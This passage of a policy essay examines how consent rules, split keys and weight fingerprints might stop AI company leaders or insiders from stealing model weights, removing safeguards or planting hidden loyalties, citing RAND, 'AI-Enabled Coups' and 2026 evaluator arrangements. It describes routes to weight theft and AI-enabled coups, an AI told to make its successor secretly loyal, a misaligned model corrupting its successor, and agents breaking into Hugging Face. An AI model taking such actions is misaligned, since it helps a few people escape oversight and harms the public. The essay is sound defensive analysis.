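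The larger problem is that a model can't run while its weights are encrypted in the ordinary way. Once two officers rebuild the key and a machine decrypts the weights, whoever controls that machine may be able to copy them. The weights of a model that answers customers all day stay decrypted. Splitting the key therefore protects backup copies and models that a company has decided not to use much better than it protects a model in service. RAND's experts hoped confidential computing, which uses special hardware to shield data while a computer processes it, would protect models in service, but in mid-2024 it was not ready for this use on AI chips.

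### The threats it covers

Two-person approval works best against an outsider who has taken over one employee's account. The attacker must also steal a second identity or write a request good enough to fool someone who may know the real employee, and the attempt may alert the company. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that the purpose of its two-person system was to make a compromise of any one account less likely to expose the weights.

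Two-person approval also stops some lone insiders, though how many depends on how independent the approvers are, as in the launch crew calculation. An engineer who is angry with the company or in debt would have to deceive a colleague or recruit him. RAND warns that recruiting may be easier than people expect, because a spy need not admit to being one. The spy can tell an employee who thinks AI should advance more slowly that the theft will slow it down, and tell another who values openness that it will make the company more transparent. A patient foreign intelligence service could approach both approvers.

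The rule can also catch honest mistakes. A colleague may notice that an engineer has asked for the wrong model or is about to copy a model to an unprotected server, but he won't catch the error if he makes the same mistake, as happened at Minot.

The same method can apply to outsiders. Companies give independent evaluators access to models, sometimes including the weights, to test for dangerous abilities. Hurel and colleagues list seven security risks of such testing, including stolen credentials, theft of the model, and access that persists. The principles they draw on include giving evaluators only the access their work requires and setting an end date for it.

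None of these systems was designed to stop the company's own leaders. Anthropic's safety policy describes its security standards as protecting models from "unauthorized access", and an instruction from the chief executive would normally count as authorisation. If he told an engineer to send a copy of the weights to a private server, the engineer could file a request citing the instruction, and a colleague who works for the same chief executive could approve it. The log would record that both followed the procedure.

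One of RAND's 38 routes to theft is "organizationally approved access", in which some or all of a company's executives may cooperate, sometimes for money and often in secret. But RAND's main safeguard on full copies, approval by several people including a senior executive, is designed to keep employees from copying a model without management's knowledge. If that executive wants the copy made, only the other approvers can refuse, and they probably work for him.

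## Whether required consents could restrain those who run an AI project

If a chief executive told an engineer to copy a model, the engineer could still refuse, and so could the colleague who had to approve the request. They are in much the same position as the officers in the Pentagon war room. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could replace people like these with systems that do not refuse. If they are right, anyone who wants a project's leader to need other people's consent would have to write that requirement into law and build it into the project's computers while the leader still needs human help.

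### How a leader could do without helpers

Seizing power has always taken many people. Even a dictator relies on soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy running, and any of them may refuse, leak the plan or stall. Davidson and colleagues consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, hacking and political strategy and can do the work of all these people. They estimate that if such AI were as efficient as the human brain, a leading company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies by 2030. The range is wide partly because nobody knows how much computation a brain performs.

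They describe three ways a leader could use this workforce. He could openly make AI systems loyal to himself, as a head of state might demand of military robots on the grounds that he is commander-in-chief. He could have the AI systems that do the company's research build a hidden loyalty to him into the next model, which would pass it on to later models, eventually including the ones the army uses. Or he could keep the strongest models for himself and a few associates, and use them to plan, persuade and hack.

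In one of their scenarios, a company replaces its senior engineers with an AI system that follows any legal instruction. Some staff want it to follow ethical rules as well, but managers say this would slow the work down. The chief executive later tells the system to make the next model secretly loyal to him, and the system does so because this may not be illegal. Under the approval rules companies use now, an engineer and an approver would both have had to go along with the order.

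The argument depends on AI far more capable than any that existed in April 2025, when Davidson and colleagues published it. They also make no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power. In 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its researchers. It found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, but that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). An Anthropic executive who wanted to hide something in a model would therefore probably still need human researchers to help.

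AI workers would not necessarily be more obedient than people. A system that reliably refused to insert hidden loyalties might be a better safeguard than an employee afraid of losing his job. Davidson and colleagues want companies to train their systems to refuse, but because whoever controls the training can remove the refusal, they also recommend security measures that work even against a company's most senior executives. They also suggest requiring several people's permission to use a model without safeguards.

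### Four acts to put under lock

Davidson and colleagues list many measures but do not set out a complete system of consent. The nuclear system provides a pattern for one. The military reserves its unlock codes and launch votes for the few steps that turn a safe weapon into a usable one. In an AI project, four acts come closest to this:

- **Copying the weights.** Anyone who moves a complete copy off the secured servers can run the model where no other control applies.
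- **Removing safeguards.** This covers running a version that never refuses a request, and switching off the monitoring or the logs. Davidson and colleagues suggest that companies might avoid making such versions at all, or make one for a particular test and then delete it.
- **Changing whom a model obeys.** Someone could train or instruct a model to put one person's wishes above the law or the company's published rules.
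- **Very large internal runs.** A leader who puts much of the company's computing power on a task that few colleagues can see has a large private workforce, even if every safeguard is on.

Splitting a key protects a model in storage but not one in use. A lock on a running model could use a fingerprint, a short string of characters calculated from all the weights. Changing even one weight almost certainly changes the fingerprint. Davidson and colleagues propose taking a fingerprint right after training, keeping it in several safe places and checking it regularly for tampering. A company could go further and set up its servers to run a model at scale only if enough key-holders had digitally signed its fingerprint. A retrained model would have a new fingerprint, so it would need new signatures.

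Researchers retrain models all the time, so no group of key-holders could approve every experiment. The rule would have to exempt small ones, perhaps those using under 1% of the company's computing power. But at a company able to run a million AI workers, 1% of the computing power could run 10,000 of them. The exemption would have to shrink as models improved, and the company's researchers would probably resist each cut.

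### Who would hold the keys

Key-holders would not restrain the chief executive if, like a launch crew, they only checked that an order was authentic. They would need to know the purpose of the request, who would get access and when that access would end, and they would need to be free to ask the engineers about it in private. They should also be people the chief executive cannot dismiss.

The number of holders matters less than how many of them are independent. Suppose there are five holders, and two of them work for the chief executive and approve whatever he asks. The other three are outsiders, each with an independent 10% chance of approving an abusive request by mistake or under pressure, and a 95% chance of being available and willing to approve a legitimate one.

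| Approvals needed, out of five | Chance that an abusive request succeeds | Chance that a legitimate request succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 99.99% |
| 4 | 2.8% | 99.3% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 86% |

If three of the five must approve, the chief executive starts with two approvals and needs to persuade only one of the three outsiders. Requiring four approvals means he must persuade two. About one legitimate request in 140 would then fail, and the company could resubmit a failed request the next day.

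The most important difference between an AI project and a nuclear force is that delay usually does less harm to an AI project. A president who has to wait may lose the silo missiles, while a company that has to wait a day to remove a safeguard usually loses only a day. There are exceptions, such as a hacking attack in progress that only an unrestricted model could help repel, so those whose consent is required would need someone on call. But in most cases the always/never dilemma is milder for AI, and the rule can give more weight to "never".

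Each holder should also be able to halt a gated act that is already under way, as one Minuteman control centre can cancel another's launch. For example, one holder could pause a training run for three days, and four of the five would have to agree to restart it sooner. Nobody should need consent to switch a model off.

The administrators of the approval software should not hold keys, just as people who know how to bypass a weapon's safeguards cannot join the two-person teams that handle it. The people a lock restrains should not choose its code either, as Strategic Air Command may have done with its code of eight zeros. The key holders would therefore need outside engineers to look for master passwords and forgotten copies.

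Requiring others' consent before an AI project's leaders can act would place them under the kind of control that the nuclear system applies to people below the president. The nuclear record shows how to build such controls, but not that a leader will tolerate them.

### Copies outside the lock

A single unapproved copy of the weights would permanently be outside the consent rule, because nobody could retrieve it. A chief executive might also have a plausible reason to ask for a copy, such as a backup in another country.

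But a copy of a model does not by itself provide a large workforce. Running a leading model at the scale that Davidson and colleagues fear takes enormous numbers of chips, which are expensive and hard to hide. A copy on a private server might support only a few AI workers. The control on large runs is therefore a useful second barrier, at least against someone who needs thousands of them.

A consent requirement would not stop someone who needs only advice. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a leader with no thought of a coup might ask an unrestricted model how to reach his goals, and learn that the best way was to seize power and how to do so while appearing innocent. A single copy of the model could provide that advice. They hope that restricting access to such models would keep the opportunity from arising.

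A company could test its controls against its own leadership by giving a team the chief executive's authority and telling it to get a decoy file the size of a real model out of the company. Davidson and colleagues recommend a similar exercise, in which a team tries to reach unrestricted models and insert hidden loyalties under realistic conditions. The company could measure how often the team succeeded, how many employees questioned the team's orders and how long the security staff took to notice.

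### Thirty thousand agents and two reviewers

A nuclear launch is a single event, but a company uses its models continuously. Suppose a company runs 30,000 AI agents at once, and each takes one consequential action an hour, such as changing shared code or sending data outside the company. If two people must each spend two minutes reviewing every action, the company needs 30,000 × 2 × 2 = 120,000 minutes of review an hour, or 2,000 reviewers on duty at all times. To cover nights and weekends with people who work 40 hours a week, it would have to employ about 8,400. Each reviewer would handle 30 requests an hour, a pace that could tempt them to approve everything.

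A two-person rule therefore could not cover everything that agents do, but it could cover the four acts. If one action in 10,000 needed consent, the same company would have three requests an hour. Two reviewers could spend half an hour on each, and three people on duty would be just enough to keep up.

Misuse that involves none of the four acts is a harder problem. Finding a flaw in someone's software is the first step both in repairing it and in attacking it. Lobbying is legal, and a political strategy may look harmless in any one conversation. Davidson and colleagues therefore want companies to log how people use the models and review the records afterwards for patterns. Reviewing a random 1% of the 30,000 hourly actions would take 20 people on duty, instead of the 2,000 needed to review them all. If a plan took 100 improper actions, the chance that at least one would be in the sample is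 about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), compared with 1% for a plan that took a single action. Reviewers would also have to recognise the sampled action as improper.

Companies could also have AI systems do the reviewing. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, tried something like this after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Their three researchers had only six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They wrote that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Better models may fix that, but the reviewer would still depend on the company. If the chief executive's staff had trained it, it could share whatever loyalty it was supposed to detect.

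To find out whether review is practical, companies could count how often each of the four acts happens in a normal month to learn how many requests reviewers would get. They could also plant fake improper requests among the real ones and record how many the reviewers caught, as airports do with dummy weapons.

### Who can rewrite the rule

Kennedy could impose coded locks on nuclear weapons despite his officers' reluctance because he outranked them. But a chief executive who adopts a consent rule for himself can also repeal it.

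AI companies can easily narrow their promises, as OpenAI seems to have done. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside his company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar pledge. On 16 November OpenAI announced narrower arrangements with four organisations and described them as part of its commitments under a White House agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the arrangements but noted that OpenAI had not mentioned Altman's pledge and appeared to be retreating from it. The company calls the arrangements a first phase, so it may go further.

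Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards they propose. They reply that some can't be removed without other people's agreement, such as the terms of a contract with a government or oversight required by law. Leaders may also be willing to take power if it fell to them but not to dismantle a system of controls to get it. And no leader can be sure that he, rather than a rival, will be in a position to seize power, so all of them have a reason to support limits now.

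The last argument is weak for a company with a clear lead, because it works only for people who don't yet know who will be ahead. This is a reason to settle the rule early. The rule should also treat changes to itself as a fifth gated act, requiring at least as many consents as the others and a waiting period of some weeks so that employees, customers and regulators could object. A statute would be firmer still, since the company could not repeal it.

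Legal documents can show whether a consent rule restrains a chief executive. A rule in a company policy that he can amend does little to restrain him. The same rule in the company's charter or a government contract, or in a law that lets outsiders sue, would show that he had given up some control.

### Rivals who do not wait

Competition supposedly leaves an AI company no time to ask for anyone's consent, much as incoming missiles supposedly leave a president none. Davidson and colleagues take speed seriously, and one of them estimates a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI takes over AI research, better software alone would bring as much progress as the previous three years. At that rate, each day would bring about as much progress as nine ordinary days. Waiting two hours for consent would lose about 18 hours of ordinary progress even if the whole company stopped work, whereas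 waiting a month for a review would lose about nine months.

A company could probably tolerate the first of these delays but not the second. A consent rule should therefore keep its holders on call, set deadlines for their answers, and not become a general safety review of each model. Most of the company's work would also continue while the holders considered a request.

But competition pushes the other way. METR found that Anthropic's development had sped up while its chief executive was calling on the industry to slow down. Anthropic removed a lot from METR's report before publication. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said this was partly to avoid giving other companies a roadmap for going faster, and accepted that it made METR's work harder to check. A company that fears its rivals that much will be reluctant to let outsiders read its requests.

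A law that bound every American company would remove the competitive disadvantage at home but not against Chinese laboratories. A company could measure the effect of the delay by trying the rule for six months and recording how long each consent took and what work stopped in the meantime. Publishing the results would provide better evidence than anyone has now.

### Evaluators inside the companies

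If the chief executive's own staff cannot be independent key-holders, outsiders will have to hold the keys, and some outside evaluators already work on site. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR's team had started work there. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such evaluators a good first step. OpenAI chose four organisations, including Apollo and METR. The terms described here for METR at Anthropic come from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, and those for Apollo come mostly from its own announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes.

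| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people with office space and company hardware | Six people for four months |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessors, without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

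Apollo's team may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, although they can say that OpenAI declined. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects the access to deepen.

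An employee with something to report may also be afraid to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC report republished by Formosa Deportiva. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but either way other employees may conclude that talking to evaluators is risky. Evaluators would then lose contact with the people most likely to know about an improper order.

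These evaluators can examine a great deal and publish much of what they find, but nobody needs their approval before acting. Apollo warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if companies give the findings little weight in decisions. The threat of publication still has some force, particularly for a company about to sell shares to the public, but it has least force against someone close to seizing power.

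Apollo is assessing whether OpenAI's models might covertly work against their developers' intentions. That assessment is not aimed at a model secretly loyal to the chief executive, which would be doing what one of its developers intended. The same records could reveal such a loyalty if somebody checked them for it. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective. Teams that could study the training data found it, but a team that could only question the model did not. Auditors looking for a hidden loyalty would therefore need the kind of access that companies are most reluctant to give.

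Consent would have to come before a model's first large internal run, not just before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might also try to corrupt its successor while still in internal use, and an executive could deliberately have a model do this.

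Money and choice of personnel weaken the evaluators' independence. Anthropic says an evaluator should not own shares in the company it examines. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, pays it directly for the work and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Mowshowitz thinks the work of Goodfire, another of OpenAI's four choices, looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying it. According to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, both companies were still seeking strict control in early October over what evaluators could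 publish. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

An evaluator who held a key would also be less impartial, because he would have a reason to defend requests he had approved. It would be better for one outside body to hold keys and another to audit how it used them. To judge whether either was independent, outsiders would need to know who pays it, who can end its contract, how often it has objected and what happened when it did.

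### The White House accord and the board

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes that nobody can enforce it in law, although Trump called it "morally binding". Under its four commitments, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company will:

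1. monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, especially on cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats
2. empower an internal team to check that the monitoring works
3. have an independent auditor or evaluator check it as well
4. set up an independent committee of its board to oversee the work and receive the reports.

None of these commitments covers who may direct a model. They concern models that misbehave, and the first includes a promise that models will not hack into systems "in unintended ways". If a chief executive ordered a model to hack into a government network, the model would be doing what he intended. The board committee is supposed to make sure that the company fixes problems, but the accord gives it no power to approve or refuse a particular act. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also has no common auditor appointed by the government and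 no single method of testing. The companies will meet to develop standards, so they could add a consent rule.

A board committee nevertheless has an advantage as a key-holder, because a company's directors already have legal authority over its chief executive and can usually dismiss him. That authority was tested in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Most of the company's employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and within five days he had agreed to return. Three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board.

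That episode is evidence that a board can use its formal power and still lose. But the directors had tried to remove a popular leader and had explained little about why. Refusing a single request from him, such as one for a version of the model that obeyed only him, would be a smaller step and easier to justify to staff. Refusing would be harder at a company whose chief executive controls most of the shareholder votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta, because he can replace the directors.

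Most questions about the committees could be answered from their founding documents, which should state whether the committee can refuse a request, whether it has its own technical staff and lawyers, and whether the chief executive can remove its members. If the companies publish these documents, outsiders will be able to tell whether a committee's consent is required or the committee only reads reports.

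### Government, and the order of June 2026

So far, only a government has stopped an AI company from offering its leading models. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic received an order, citing national security, to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quoted Anthropic's statement that it would have to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called the order an escalation in the use of export controls to restrict access to AI.

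The order shows that officials can impose a halt within hours without the company's agreement. No evaluator or board committee has done anything comparable. But Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, so neither the company nor the public could judge whether the halt was justified. Someone who can withhold a required consent without giving reasons can act as arbitrarily as the person the requirement is supposed to restrain.

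The order also did not restrict the people a consent rule is mainly meant to restrain. It covered foreigners, because export controls exist to keep technology from them, so an American chief executive could have gone on using both models inside the company. Officials had no say over what he did with them, since the government had gained the power to cut off access but not to approve or refuse requests.

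The US government's other powers mostly let it only inspect AI models. An executive order that Trump signed on 2 June asks companies to give the government access to advanced models for a month before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). A month may be enough to find a dangerous capability, but the company will probably have been using the model internally before then. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported in August that the government was not publishing the rules for its reviews, so outsiders cannot check whether the rules address misuse by a company's own leaders.

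States can also act. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general alleged the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A lawsuit comes after the event, but a court that ruled against the company might be able to order outside supervision, which a chief executive would find difficult to undo.

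The strongest objection to a government key is that the president might control it. Davidson and colleagues list heads of state and leaders of AI projects among the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. An official whom the president could dismiss might refuse the chief executive's request but approve the president's. If the government took over AI development in a single national project, as some in Washington have proposed, the same person might end up in charge of both the project and its overseers. For that case, Davidson and colleagues suggest that the legislature approve appointments and removals at the top, and that the most serious decisions require approval from several officials or even the legislature.

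Congress as a whole would be as slow here as in a nuclear crisis. It could instead appoint a few inspectors for fixed terms, some chosen by each party, and let them hold one or two of the keys. A president might still pressure them, but he could not simply replace them. The most important evidence would be whether an inspector or agency has ever halted a project that the president wanted to go ahead. The June order doesn't show this, because the president's own administration issued it.
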